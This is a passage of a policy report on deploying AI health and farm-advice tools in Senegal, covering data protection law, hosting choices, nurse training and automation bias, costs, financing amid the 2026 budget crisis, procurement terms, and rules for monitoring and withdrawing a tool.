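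No breach of the patient record was publicly known by then either. But the DPI is growing, medical files are attractive to blackmailers, and a stolen medical history can't be replaced the way a password can.

### What the law requires

Senegal's main law on personal data, Act 2008-12, long predates language models. DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Senegal* explains that the act classes health data as sensitive. A tool that handles symptoms therefore faces stricter rules than one that handles rice prices.

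An independent authority, the Commission de Protection des Données Personnelles (CDP), enforces the act. According to its *Avis trimestriel* (2025), the CDP checks whether organisations collect and use personal data lawfully and securely, examines requests for authorisation and handles complaints. It can also withdraw an authorisation and impose fines of up to 100 million CFA francs (about $177,000), which could close a start-up but would have little effect on a global technology company.

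The CDP has less power in practice than the law gives it. We Are Tech Africa's *Senegal and Paradigm Initiative Forge Key Alliance for Pan-African Data Protection* attributes the law's incomplete application to a lack of technical resources, training and awareness.

The act's rules on transfers abroad matter most for AI. An organisation may send personal data to another country only if that country protects privacy sufficiently and the organisation informs the CDP first. The act makes an exception for occasional, small transfers, for instance when the person has expressly agreed. An app that sends every consultation to a model in the United States would not qualify, because its transfers are neither occasional nor small. Its operator would need to show that the destination offers enough protection or persuade the CDP to accept other guarantees, such as a strict contract.

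Reform of the act has been slow. JONCTION, a Senegalese digital rights organisation, discussed a draft replacement in *Ce que vous devez savoir sur avant projet de loi portant protection* (2020). The government unveiled a new draft in January 2026, which was still in development mid-year, according to Cherry's *Legal updates surrounding Senegal’s New Deal Technologique (NDT) Horizon 2034*.

A second law moved much faster. In August 2026 the Assembly unanimously adopted a bill on critical information infrastructure and digital security, as ITWeb Africa's *Senegal adopts critical infrastructure law* reports. The committee's rapporteur, Ousmane Diop (2026), in *Rapport sur le projet de loi N° 25/2026*, summarises how the digital minister explained it:

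- State data must stay in Senegal in principle, with exceptions because the country still depends on foreign technology.
- Decrees will set the hosting rules for all other data.
- Private companies may host data in Senegal if they meet standards that the National Cybersecurity Authority will write.
- The text does not name AI, because the technology changes too quickly, but technical standards will deal with it.

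Two tools from the same hub could therefore face different rules. Records from a public health post are probably state data, so the fever app would need an exception to use a foreign model. A farmer's questions to a private advice service probably fall into the other group, so the rules for them would depend on a decree. Neither the decrees nor the standards were known to have appeared by early December 2026.

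Senegal had no known rule by then written specifically for AI tools or medical software. A health tool has to respect patients' privacy, but it is unclear whether any regulator must check that its advice is safe. The Kenyan regulator's decision on AI Consult shows that such a tool can fall outside existing rules. Until Senegal decides, the hub's own tests may be the only safety check on a start-up's tool before the public uses it.

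### Where the 2023 AI strategy fits

According to *Senegal National Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Road Map* (2026), Senegal's 2023 AI strategy recognised that existing laws contain gaps and take too little account of the ethics of AI. The strategy planned a governance body, a national ethics committee and impact assessments for high-risk systems. It also proposed regulatory sandboxes, in which a company can test a product under a regulator's supervision before the full rules apply.

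The strategy is a plan to 2028, not a law, so a start-up can ignore it without penalty. Nobody had evaluated it by April 2026. Its aims also conflict, because it describes current regulation as too protective and too little concerned with innovation. The attacks on state agencies since it was published make it harder to accept that regulation is too protective, though slow or unpredictable approval can stop a useful tool.

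The strategy also proposed a data lake, a large shared store of public and private data organised by sector. Researchers in Dakar could use it to train models on Senegalese cases. But keeping medical data in one place would give attackers a single target, and the state should probably show that it can protect the DPI before it builds such a store. BMZ Digital.Global's *Recap* describes a separate national data strategy with 59 actions for the same period.

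Without waiting for any of this, the hub could write an impact assessment for each health tool, send it to the CDP and publish it. The assessment would list what data the tool collects, where the data goes, who can see it and what happens to a patient if the tool is wrong. A sandbox could start with one tool, a few health posts and a CDP official who can stop the test.

### Foreign models or local hosting

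A Senegalese tool can send its questions to a commercial model abroad or run an open model on a server in Senegal.

The foreign model is usually cheaper at first. Agweyu and colleagues found a cost of $0.04 per patient in Nairobi, and at that rate 1 million visits a year would cost $40,000 in fees. If two local servers, their electricity and part of an engineer's salary cost $80,000 a year (a figure invented for illustration), local hosting would be cheaper only above 2 million visits a year. Several tools could share the servers, which would lower that threshold for each one.

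The foreign model is also better at present, especially in Wolof, as Orange's tests showed. The difference is probably smaller for an app that nurses use in French. Larger open models do better than the small ones Orange trained, but they need more expensive servers.

Local hosting protects a service from a foreign supplier's decisions and puts the server under the authority of Senegalese courts. But a server's location is a poor guide to how well its operator protects it, and the DAF attack hit servers that belonged to the Senegalese state. Thiam suggests asking a host whether national staff could take over if a contractor left, and how long it would take to restore a minimum service after a severe attack. He writes that Senegal has no agreed answers to these questions. The hub should get answers in writing from SENUM or any private host before it moves a medical tool there.

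The best starting point is probably a mixed design, in which patient files stay on a server in Senegal and the app removes the name, address and patient number before it sends anything abroad. The model receives "girl, 4, fever for three days, malaria test positive" and any relevant history, such as her weight and allergies.

This reduces the risk but does not remove it. Nurses sometimes type names into free-text notes, and a rare disease in a small village can be enough to identify a patient. Voice recordings are even harder to make anonymous, so speech recognition should run in Senegal where possible. The law may also still treat the data as personal if the clinic can trace it back to the patient, which is another reason to ask the CDP first. The contract should forbid the supplier to train on the data and require it to delete the data after a short period. The start-up should also build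 the app so it can switch to a local model if the decrees require it or the number of visits justifies the cost.

### Checking the connections before expansion

The hub could test a connected health tool at ten health posts in about two weeks:

1. **Time 100 visits with the tool and 100 without it.** If the tool adds more than a minute per patient, nurses in busy posts will probably stop using it.
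2. **Follow 50 referrals.** Count how many summaries the receiving doctor opened before seeing the patient, and how many replies reached the nurse.
3. **Compare 200 patient files with paper records.** Count duplicates and wrong matches separately, because a wrong match is far more dangerous.
4. **Disconnect the tool for a day.** The nurse should be able to keep working, and each entry should reach the patient record exactly once after the connection returns.
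5. **Register someone who has no papers.** The visit should go ahead as normal.
6. **Ask who has opened a particular file.** The host should be able to produce a complete list within a day.

The third check needs the most follow-up. If the hub finds no wrong matches in 200 files, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, by the same rule of thumb as for dangerous answers. Among the 834,810 patients in the record, a rate of 1.5 percent would give about 12,500 people somebody else's medical history. The hub should repeat this check on a larger sample as each new region joins, and give nurses an easy way to report a file that doesn't match the patient.

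## Training people to use the tools, and the jobs promised

At the launch in Dakar, Boubacar Roger Thiam urged young and older people to enrol and learn AI skills. Ba reports that Thiam also spoke of recruitment into new jobs that would not necessarily be "glamour". Ba does not name a course, an employer or a number of jobs. Thiam's warning about glamour is realistic, because much of the work of scaling an AI tool is answering calls, checking translations and showing nurses how to use it.

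### The national job targets

The government wants more than 500 certified technology start-ups by 2034 and about 150,000 direct jobs in the sector, according to Ecofin Agency. Onyeagoro writes of "hundreds of thousands of jobs", which may include indirect ones.

StartupBlink, a research company, counted about 60 active start-ups in Senegal in the spring of 2026. Reaching 500 in eight years would take growth of about 30 percent a year. The two counts aren't quite comparable, since a start-up can be active without a state certificate.

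Even 500 start-ups with 20 employees each would supply only 10,000 jobs, or about 7 percent of the target of 150,000. To supply them all, the start-ups would need an average of 300 employees, and few get that big. Most of the jobs would have to come from telecoms operators, outsourcing companies and other established employers.

UniPod, the students' innovation centre that opened in April 2026, is one of the first concrete steps, and the government plans to copy it across the country. But its $1 million budget comes to less than $7 for each job in the target. The number of students who pass through UniPod will be a poor measure of employment. A better one would be how many of its teams still have paying customers and staff two years after they leave.

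### How many jobs the hub could pay for

The hub's own payroll will be tiny by comparison. A rough estimate can use salaries from the state's recent health recruitment. Dia (2026), in *Bassirou Sarr prévoit 3 000 recrutements supplémentaires*, reports that the first 2,500 posts cost more than 14 billion CFA francs a year, or about 5.6 million francs each. That is roughly $9,900 at the exchange rate Koussa used in September in *Mondialisation de l’IA*.

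If the hub gets a third of the $10 million partnership over three years, it has about $1.1 million a year. Suppose that half goes to salaries and the rest to computing, travel, tests and grants:

$556,000 ÷ $9,900 ≈ 56 posts

The health figure is an average cost to the state, not a technology salary. Engineers will cost more and some data workers less. The figure may also leave out the monthly housing allowance of 100,000 francs that health staff receive. Including it would reduce the number of posts to about 46.

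The team below would use up the 56 posts' worth of money. The numbers of people and relative costs are invented.

| Job | Work | People | Cost of each, in average health posts | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | Connect tools to public records and fix faults | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| Managers and evaluators | Choose tools and run tests | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Trainers | Teach health workers and farm advisers | 8 | 1 | 8 |
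| Support staff | Answer users' calls | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Translators | Check Wolof, Pulaar and Serer | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Data labellers | Transcribe recordings and mark answers right or wrong | 8 | 0.5 | 4 |
| **All** | | **40** | | **56** |

Forty jobs are one for every 3,750 in the national target. A budget the size of Rwanda's recorded grant would pay for a little over 80. Even if all $10 million went to salaries for three years, it would cover fewer than 340 posts at average pay. The hub could create more jobs indirectly, through start-ups that win contracts, but those jobs will last only if customers keep buying the start-ups' products.

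Labelling work can also end quickly. If two health workers each check 3,000 spoken answers, at four minutes per answer, the work takes 400 hours in total, or ten weeks for one person working full time. Recruiters should therefore make clear that these jobs are short contracts.

Experienced specialists may be harder to find than labellers. In October 2026 Maïssa Mbaye, president of the Senegalese association of computer science researchers, warned that without experts Senegal would feel the full force of AI and be unable to defend itself, according to allAfrica's *Un chercheur alerte sur le risque de 'subir de plein fouet l'IA'* (2026). GSMA's *The Africa AI Language Model Project* describes senior African specialists leaving for Europe and the Gulf. If the hub trains good engineers and pays them public salaries, they may leave for other employers.

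Some suitable training already exists on a small scale. The *Appel à Candidatures* from Cheikh Anta Diop University (UCAD) advertises ten four-month internships at the university's data and AI centre, in fields including health and agriculture. The Dakar campus of AIMS, a network of African mathematics institutes, offers professional certificates, including one in AI for agriculture, according to AIMS Senegal's *Professional Training* (2026). Ten interns could fill a quarter of the hypothetical team, but they would need experienced supervisors.

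### What nurses have to learn

The largest group to train is the staff who will use the tools, most of whom already have jobs. Training for the nurse with the fever app has to cover three decisions.

Nurses should be trained to examine the child and write down a first diagnosis before opening the app's advice. A child having convulsions needs treatment and a referral at once, so the nurse shouldn't stop to type. The training should also name the patients the app was not built for, such as newborns.

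Nurses should reject the app's advice when it conflicts with what they see or hear during the consultation. If the app recommends a medicine to which the mother says the child is allergic, the nurse should not give it. Other cases are harder because the nurse may be wrong, so the training has to cover whom to phone when the nurse and the app disagree about something serious. It should also make clear that nobody will be punished for a reasonable decision to ignore the app.

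Nurses should be able to report an error with one button, which saves the question, the app's advice and the nurse's comment. Somebody has to reply within a few days, or nurses will stop using it. There should also be a phone number for reporting dangerous advice, answered by someone with the authority to switch the app off everywhere.

Practice cases would show whether the training worked. Suppose a nurse gets 20 cases, and the AI tool gives wrong advice in five of them. A nurse who accepts all the advice scores 75 percent but misses every error, so trainers should score nurses' responses to good and bad advice separately.

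A single course probably won't be enough. At Penda Health in Nairobi, errors clearly fell only after individual coaching and improvements to the tool. Giving 2,000 Senegalese nurses half a day of coaching each month would take 12,000 days a year. At 220 working days each, the hub would need 55 coaches, which is almost its entire payroll in the earlier estimate. District supervisors who already visit health posts would have to do most of the coaching, and the ministry would have to free up time for them.

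### Following bad advice

Penda's clinicians often kept AI Consult's harmful advice in their final notes, but that does not show how often they would have made the same mistakes without the tool. Experiments with planted errors come closer to measuring this.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others, and the gap was 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, scores on those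 cases fell by about 28 points.

This experiment was small, and a tool that is wrong half the time would never reach a clinic. But these doctors had already taken a course, so the result suggests that a course may not solve the problem.

Experience helps people catch an AI tool's mistakes, but not reliably. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays using suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80 percent of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

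The general pattern probably applies to Senegalese nurses and community health workers, but the percentages do not. Unlike a doctor working from a written case, a nurse can examine the child again. But a nurse alone in a rural post has no colleague to ask, and a community health worker has much less medical training than any of the doctors in these experiments. Community health workers may benefit most from good advice and also be the least able to recognise bad advice. A narrower tool would be sensible for them, such as one that only checks for danger signs and recommends referral.

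Clinicians in the Nairobi trial often ignored good advice from the AI, which is also a problem. If the training consists only of warnings about AI, nurses may stop reading the advice altogether.

### Losing skills, or never gaining them

Over-reliance on a tool does harm while people are using it, but skill loss becomes apparent when the tool is unavailable, which in a rural health post could be any day the connection fails.

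The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The study compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. This is a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

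The study did not randomly assign patients to be examined before or after the change, so the later patients may have been healthier or the doctors busier. It also covered only about three months before the change and three months after. The study is a good reason to measure skill loss elsewhere, but it does not prove that AI caused the loss it found.

The finding applies to Senegal less well than the results of the experiments on bad advice. Searching a moving image for small growths takes constant attention, and a doctor may become less attentive when software marks the growths on the screen. A nurse who writes a diagnosis before seeing any advice still practises making one. Penda's clinicians, who also write first and get comments afterwards, even learned to avoid some errors. The design of the tool may therefore affect skills more than the use of AI itself.

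New staff are a bigger worry than experienced nurses, because a graduate who has used the app since the first day of work may never develop the skills to work without it. No known study had measured this effect among Senegalese health workers by early December 2026. The hub could do so cheaply by testing nurses, without the app, on ten practice cases before it arrives and ten similar ones every six months afterwards. If the scores fall, the ministry could schedule regular days without the app or delay it for new graduates.

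### Can AI ease the staff shortage?

Dia (2026), in *les 2 500 recrutements restent loin des besoins*, reports that Senegal's planning documents mention a deficit of 18,000 health workers. After five years without recruitment, one health district had permanent staff in fewer than 30 percent of its posts. Patients in some areas travel 15 to 30 kilometres for a consultation.

The government was still hiring the 2,500 recruits in October, according to allAfrica's *Emploi et protection sociale* (2026). It plans to hire 3,000 more, but *l'État annonce un nouveau recrutement de 3 000 agents* gives no timetable or breakdown by profession. If every post were filled and nobody left, the two rounds would cover 31 percent of the deficit. At the same cost per post, filling the remaining 12,500 would take about 70 billion francs ($123 million) a year.

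Bill Gates thinks AI could help African health systems offset aid cuts, according to ITWeb Africa's *Gates, OpenAI unite for $50m AI health initiative in Africa*. An expert quoted by AFD, the French development agency, says AI is already making up for staff shortages in health, farming and education.

The case for using AI to improve care is stronger than the case for using it to replace staff. WHO's *Africa’s health workforce expands but shortages, unemployment and migration intensify* (2026) reports that African health workers correctly diagnose about 62 percent of cases and treat 40 percent of those appropriately, so about one patient in four gets both the right diagnosis and the right treatment. By giving health workers better advice, AI could plausibly raise that share where the medicines are available.

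The app could ease the shortage or worsen it, depending on whether it makes visits shorter or longer. Suppose a nurse spends ten minutes on each of 40 patients. If the app saves a minute per visit, the nurse can see 44 patients in the same time. Across 1,000 nurses, that equals the work of about 110 extra nurses, which is useful but less than 1 percent of the deficit. If the app adds a minute, the nurse can see only 36. Training and error reports also take time, and faster visits don't shorten a patient's 30-kilometre journey unless the tool also makes care available closer to home.

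A lack of trained people only partly explains the shortage of health workers. WHO counts 943,000 unemployed health workers across Africa in 2024, while the region has only 46 percent of the workers it needs. In Senegal, a union of private health school directors has asked the government not to exclude qualified nursing and midwifery graduates from the new posts. If graduates are waiting for jobs, the main obstacle is the money to pay them, which an app doesn't provide.

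It could, however, give an official with a tight budget a reason not to find the money. A nurse who sees 40 patients a day for 250 days handles 10,000 visits a year. At the Nairobi fee of $0.04 a visit, the model would cost $400 a year, so the money for one average health post would cover the model fees for about 25 nurses. The comparison is misleading because it leaves out the cost of phones and support, and because an app can't give an injection or deliver a baby.

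There is no sign that this has happened in Senegal, where the government announced the 3,000 posts ten days before it launched the hub. On 12 November the labour minister, Mamadou Lamine Dianté, proposed that the state, employers and unions draw up a national framework to anticipate changes to jobs and strengthen skills, according to allAfrica's *Entrée de l'IA dans le monde du travail* (2026). Health unions could use those talks to ask for a written rule that AI tools never count towards a health post's required staff.

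The ministry could also check whether such a rule works. If districts are chosen by lottery to get the fever app first, the ministry can compare hiring in districts with and without the app. If nursing vacancies stay open longer in the districts with it, officials are probably treating the app as a substitute for nurses.

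## Keeping a tool running after the grant ends

Coaches, repairs and model fees cost money every year, but a grant ends on a fixed date. Uganda ran into this problem early, when few projects had a plan for the years after their grants ended.

### Uganda's pilots and the 2012 halt

A World Bank blog post on "pilotitis" mapped more than 50 digital health pilots in Uganda. It predicted that most would "remain as pilots for life" because their designers had not planned for scale from the start. *Barriers and opportunities to implementation of sustainable e-Health programmes in Uganda*, a review of 48 articles, also found that most projects were proofs of concept that worked in one small setting and had no means of continuing.

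In January 2012 Uganda's health ministry halted new digital health projects until it had written comprehensive guidelines. But James Zere, writing for the Ugandan health-rights group CEHURD, says a project could still go ahead with administrative approval. According to *A mixed methods approach to prioritizing components of Uganda’s eHealth environment*, the government acted because the pilots were largely uncoordinated and it wanted public and donor money to do more good.

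The halt did not solve the problem. ICTworks, a site on technology in development, reports a later moratorium and doubts that it will change much, because the government had already tried one. A halt limits the number of new projects but doesn't provide a budget for the ones that work.

One Ugandan system, mTRAC, did become a national service. It lets health facilities report to the government by text message. SDSN TReNDS's *Data sharing via SMS strengthens Uganda's health system* describes two other parts, an anonymous hotline for complaints about local facilities and a text service for people's views on development. Volunteer village health teams also take part, using their own phones.

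mTRAC probably lasted because it asked for so little. Staff already had the phones, the reports were ones the ministry needed anyway, and the ministry had a reason of its own to keep the system going. Donors also helped to pay for it. An AI adviser is harder to sustain, because it has to be tested again whenever the model changes and a text-message form does not.

### What a tool costs each year

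The cost of each use of a tool is:

cost per use = (yearly fixed costs + uses × variable cost per use) ÷ uses

Fixed costs, such as an engineer's salary, stay the same however often nurses open the app. The variable cost is mostly the model fee.

Model suppliers charge by the token. In September 2026, list prices for a million input tokens ranged from $0.75 for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash to $10 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026). At those prices, a clinic note of 1,500 tokens would cost about a tenth of a cent to read with the first model and 1.5 cents with the second. Suppliers also charge for the model's answer, usually at a higher rate.

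Several studies put the total fee per case at a few cents or less. *MoBayes* (2026) reports 0.9 to 2 cents per diagnostic session with small models. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a model costing about 2 cents per case performed within 5 percent of the best model. So the 4 cents per patient in the Nairobi trial is a cautious figure for a simple tool.

The example below applies it to the fever app, first in the eight health posts of the pilot and then in 1,000 posts, a round number for national use. Each post uses the app 1,000 times a year. The prices come from sources cited earlier and the quantities are invented:

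- **Staff:** an average new health worker costs the state about $9,900 a year, and an engineer or evaluator three times that. The pilot has one engineer and one support worker. The national service has four engineers, one evaluator and ten support workers.
- **Coaching:** one nurse in each post gets half a day a month, which comes to $270 a year in coaches' pay.
- **Phone and data:** each post gets the cheapest internet phone, at $31, every year and a gigabyte of data a month at $1.63.

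| Yearly cost | Pilot: 8 posts, 8,000 uses | National: 1,000 posts, 1 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Central staff | $39,600 | $247,500 |
| Coaching | $2,200 | $270,000 |
| Phones and data | $400 | $50,600 |
| Model fees | $300 | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$42,500** | **$608,100** |
| **Cost per use** | **$5.31** | **$0.61** |

The cost per use falls by a factor of almost nine, to 61 cents, but the yearly bill rises fourteenfold, to $608,100. A start-up will naturally quote the cost per use, but the finance ministry has to fund the whole yearly bill.

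Coaching is the largest cost nationally, although it is a small cost in the pilot. The formula counts it as fixed because it doesn't depend on how often nurses use the app, but it grows with every post that joins. A national budget that added only model fees to the pilot's fixed costs would come to about $82,000, less than a seventh of the real total.

The estimate is also low. It leaves out travel, electricity, servers and the start-up's profit, and a $31 phone may not last a year of daily use.

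If nurses opened the app half as often, the total cost would fall by only $20,000 and the cost per use would rise to $1.18.

The choice of model matters less, unless the hub picks a very expensive one. *KlinikeBench* (2026), in which language models play the clinician, found costs from 2 cents to $1.09 per task. The most expensive model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 24.3 percent of tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 28.8 percent at 20 cents per task. At those prices, the fever app would cost $1.66 per use with GPT-6 Astra and 77 cents with Claude Opus 5.5. The cheapest model succeeded in only 7.5 percent of tasks, so choosing it to save a little more would also be a mistake. The fever app should cost less per use than these estimates with any of the models, because checking a nurse's note is less demanding than the benchmark's tasks.

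Language also affects the fee, because models split words in many African languages into more tokens. *The African Language Tax* (2026) estimates that a health triage service handling 200,000 questions a month would pay $51,147 a year in English, $69,081 in Hausa, $96,128 in Kinyarwanda and $376,678 in Amharic, which has its own script. Fees for Wolof written in Latin letters are probably closer to those for Hausa or Kinyarwanda. Doubling the fever app's fee would add $40,000 a year, which does not justify denying Wolof speakers a version they can use.

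### What $50,000 a clinic might buy

Horizon 1000, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI programme, has $50 million for 1,000 clinics. That averages $50,000 per clinic, or nearly $17,000 a year over three years. The fever app costs $608 per post in the national example.

The two figures measure different things. OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026) describes the commitment as "funding and technology" for the clinics and their communities, and Lichtenberg (2026), writing in Fortune, also lists technical support. Part of the $50 million may therefore be access to OpenAI's models, valued at a price OpenAI sets. The rest could go to computers, internet connections, electronic records, training, evaluation and programme management. The partners have not published a breakdown.

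Press reports can also overstate how much of the money is for one country. *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (allAfrica, 2026) puts the $50 million at the top of its list of projects in Rwanda, but Rwanda is only the first of several countries in the program (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026).

The average is a poor guide to running costs, since a computer bought in 2026 doesn't need replacing in 2027. If a tenth of the spending recurred each year, the 1,000 clinics would need $5 million a year from 2029, and it is not clear who would pay. A government that joins such a programme should ask what share will recur before the first clinic gets its equipment.

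### Who could pay

The **health ministry** is the natural payer for a tool its nurses use. The $608,100 equals the yearly cost of about 61 average health workers, so the ministry would have to believe the app does more good than 61 extra workers. It can't yet know this, because no trial has shown that such a tool makes patients healthier.

An insurer might add the 61 cents to what it pays a clinic for a visit if the tool saved the insurer at least that much. The antibiotic saving in the Nairobi trial, 15 cents per patient, would cover only about a quarter of it. Someone else would still have to pay for uninsured patients.

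Charging patients is the worst option for a health tool. People who are ill would pay the 61 cents, and even that small amount might keep some of the poorest at home. Farmers could reasonably pay something for advice that earns them money, though the Nigerian study found they would pay only a dollar or two a year.

Telecoms companies could offer free data or calls. For the fever app, free data would save about $20,000 a year, or 3 percent of its total cost. Free calls would be worth far more to a voice service for farmers, because call time is a large part of its cost. The hub should make sure any offer covers customers of every network.

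A new donor could take over from the Gates Foundation, but donors are getting scarcer. Horizon 1000 began about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. In *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026), Mark Suzman concedes that efficiencies from AI cannot make up for the billions that governments have cut. Even with a new donor, the tool would need another source of money when the second grant ended.

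A gradual handover is probably best. For instance, the ministry could pay a quarter of the cost in the first year of national use, half in the second and all of it from the fourth. Its share in the first year would be about $152,000. If the ministry won't pay that while a donor covers the rest, it is unlikely to pay four times as much later.

The ministry also has to start budgeting for the tool early. Deputies were examining the 2027 budget in November 2026. If the hub's money runs out in October 2029, the tool will need a line in the 2030 budget, and ministries will be preparing their requests for that budget months before the grant ends.

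### Senegal's public finances in late 2026

The state is in a bad position to take on new costs. allAfrica's *Dette du pays* (2026) reports that public debt exceeds 130 percent of GDP, after the discovery of debt left out of earlier accounts. On 1 September, the government announced that it would restructure its debt. In late October, Moody's cut Senegal's credit rating to Ca, a grade that means it considers default the most likely outcome. The government was still paying its bondholders on time in November, but it has about €365 million due in March 2027.

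Much depends on the International Monetary Fund. Senegal and the IMF began talks on a new programme in October 2025, according to the IMF's *Frequently Asked Questions on Senegal*. Reuters' *Senegal agrees to restore 'debt sustainability' in return for IMF programme* (2026) reports that they reached a provisional agreement eleven months later on a three-year, $2.2 billion loan package. The IMF's board must still approve the package, but first wants a final budget framework, corrective measures on the misreported debt, and financing assurances from Senegal's partners.

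President Faye says Senegal has met the second and third conditions. The budget is the obstacle, according to *Traitement de la dette sénégalaise* (Sane, 2026), and the board did not approve the programme in November as planned. The National Assembly, led by Ousmane Sonko, Faye's former ally and now his rival, rejected the revised 2026 budget on 3 November. On 18 November, 128 of its 165 members voted down the first part of the 2027 budget (allAfrica, *L'Assemblée nationale rejette partiellement le projet de loi de finances 2027*, 2026), stopping work on the rest. The next day Faye put the revised 2026 budget into force by decree. Deputies replied with a resolution warning civil servants not to apply it.

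These events affect the hub because a health official needs a valid budget line to sign a contract for an AI tool, and in early December Senegal had no adopted budget for 2027. Officials may also hesitate to start anything new while the president and the Assembly disagree about which spending is legal.

The fever app would cost CFA344 million a year at about 565 CFA francs to the dollar, the rate implied by allAfrica's *Un accord de 1243 milliards de FCFA trouvé entre les deux parties* (2026). The March debt payment is about CFA240 billion, roughly 700 times as much. Senegal could afford the app even now if ministers wanted it enough, but the same is true of every other small programme. allAfrica's *Cheikh Diba défend le projet de budget 2027* (2026) reports that the finance minister, Cheikh Diba, presented the 2027 budget as one of recovery and social priorities. Under such a budget, a tool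 that helps nurses treat children has a better chance of being funded than one that mainly helps start-ups.

The national digital strategy, the New Deal Technologique, also has a funding gap. In September 2025, the state still had to find CFA155 billion of the CFA1,105 billion budget, or 14 percent. One English summary wrongly gives the gap as "$155 million". At the same exchange rate, it is about $274 million, more than 27 times the $10 million partnership with the Gates Foundation. The figure predates the debt restructuring, and the gap may have grown since if the government was counting on loans for the rest of the budget.

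The hub should assume that public money will arrive late. Running one tool that the ministry can afford would be safer than running five that all need money in the same difficult year.

### Buying a tool without getting trapped

A pilot often begins with free offers, such as software and a year of model use. By the time the first invoice arrives, nurses have learned the app and the start-up has connected it to the patient record, so changing supplier would mean repeating that work. To avoid being locked in, the ministry can ask for a written price for the fourth year before it accepts the free first year.

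It can also hold a tender once the pilot is over. The tender should describe the job, for instance "advise nurses on feverish children according to the national guidelines", rather than the product that already does it, so that more than one company can win.

The fever app depends on the Dakar start-up that built it and the company whose model it uses. If the model company tripled its fee from 4 to 12 cents, the cost per use would rise only from 61 to 69 cents. The company can do more damage by withdrawing the model, because the replacement may give different advice. Losing the start-up would be worst, because there may be nobody else who knows how to repair the app.

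The ministry has little power over a global model company, which will usually offer a customer this small its standard terms. It has much more over the start-up. The contract with the start-up could include these terms:

- **Price:** a ceiling on yearly increases, with model fees listed separately so that the ministry can see who raised them.
- **Model changes:** no change of model or instructions without notice and a passed test, and at least six months' warning if a model is to disappear.
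- **A second model:** proof once a year that the app works with another company's model.
- **Data:** a full copy of the records, in a format that other software can read, whenever the ministry asks and at the end of the contract.
- **Code:** a current copy of the app's code with a third party, which hands it to the ministry if the start-up closes.
- **Repairs:** a maximum time to fix a fault, with a smaller payment when the start-up misses it.
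- **Exit:** the right to stop without a penalty if the tool fails its safety tests, and three months of help with the handover.

A start-up with twelve employees will charge more for these terms, or may refuse some of them. If the ministry can get only three, it should insist on the data, the code and control over model changes, because it can't easily replace any of those later.

The hubs in Senegal, Rwanda and Nigeria could also negotiate with model companies together. They have the same funder and want similar tools, and a joint contract for three countries would get more attention than one for 1,000 health posts.

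### Checking the tool in routine use

A good trial result applies to the version that researchers tested, and versions can change quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* describes the system in the later of two large studies at Penda Health in Nairobi as a separate one, AI Consult 2.0. The lower error rates in the first study therefore can't simply be credited to AI Consult 2.0 or any later version.

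Re-testing is cheap compared with the other costs of running a tool. Repeating the 300-question language test in Wolof, Pulaar and Serer would take health workers 120 hours and cost under $700 at average pay, so the hub could afford to do it after every model update.

The start-up can catch many unannounced updates by sending the model the same 50 questions every night and alerting a doctor when the substance of an answer changes.

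A small set of figures is enough for the rest. The limits in this table are suggestions for the fever app, and the health ministry should set its own before national use begins.

| What to check | How | How often | When to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of children with fever for whom the nurse opened the app | Monthly | Below 25 percent in a district |
| Error reports | Reports from nurses, and the time until someone replied | Weekly | Any report of serious harm, or no reply within five days |
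| Quality of advice | Doctors read a random sample of visits | Every three months | Dangerous advice in more than 1 percent of the sample |
| New versions | The full question test | Before each release | Any language misses its pass mark |
| Cost | Total spending divided by uses | Yearly | Cost per use is double the plan |

Error reports are misleading on their own. If they fall from 40 a month to five, the app may have improved, or nurses may have given up on reporting. The random sample shows which is more likely.

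The hub needs all of these figures broken down by region, sex and language. A random sample of 300 visits from across the country might include only about 30 with Serer speakers, too few to detect any but very serious problems. Sampling 300 visits from each language group, half of them involving girls, would be better. At ten minutes a visit, reviewing three groups would take doctors 150 hours every quarter, or about a third of one person's working time.

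### When to withdraw a tool

The written rule for withdrawing a tool, which the hub and the ministry should agree on before they expand it, could have three stages:

1. **Suspend at once** if the app's advice probably contributed to a death or serious injury, if it shows nurses the wrong patient's history, or if a new version fails its test. In the last case the old version can come back the same day, provided the supplier still offers it.
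2. **Allow three months for repairs** if use, quality or cost crosses its limit. The app can keep running in districts where the figures are good.
3. **Withdraw the app** if the repairs don't work, if a better tool or a printed chart does the same job for less, or if nobody has budgeted for the following year.

If only the Pulaar version fails, the ministry can withdraw that version alone, as long as Pulaar speakers get something in its place.

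The person who applies the rule should not work for the start-up or the hub, since both look worse when a tool shuts down. A named doctor at the health ministry would be a better choice, and should have the right to suspend the app without first asking the minister. The ministry should publish the reason for each withdrawal.

Withdrawing the app also costs money, because someone has to copy its notes into the patient record, tell every post which day it will stop, and collect the phones. The hub could set aside a few months of running costs from the grant at the start to cover this work. Health posts should also keep their printed treatment charts on the wall while the app is in use, because nurses will need them as soon as it stops.
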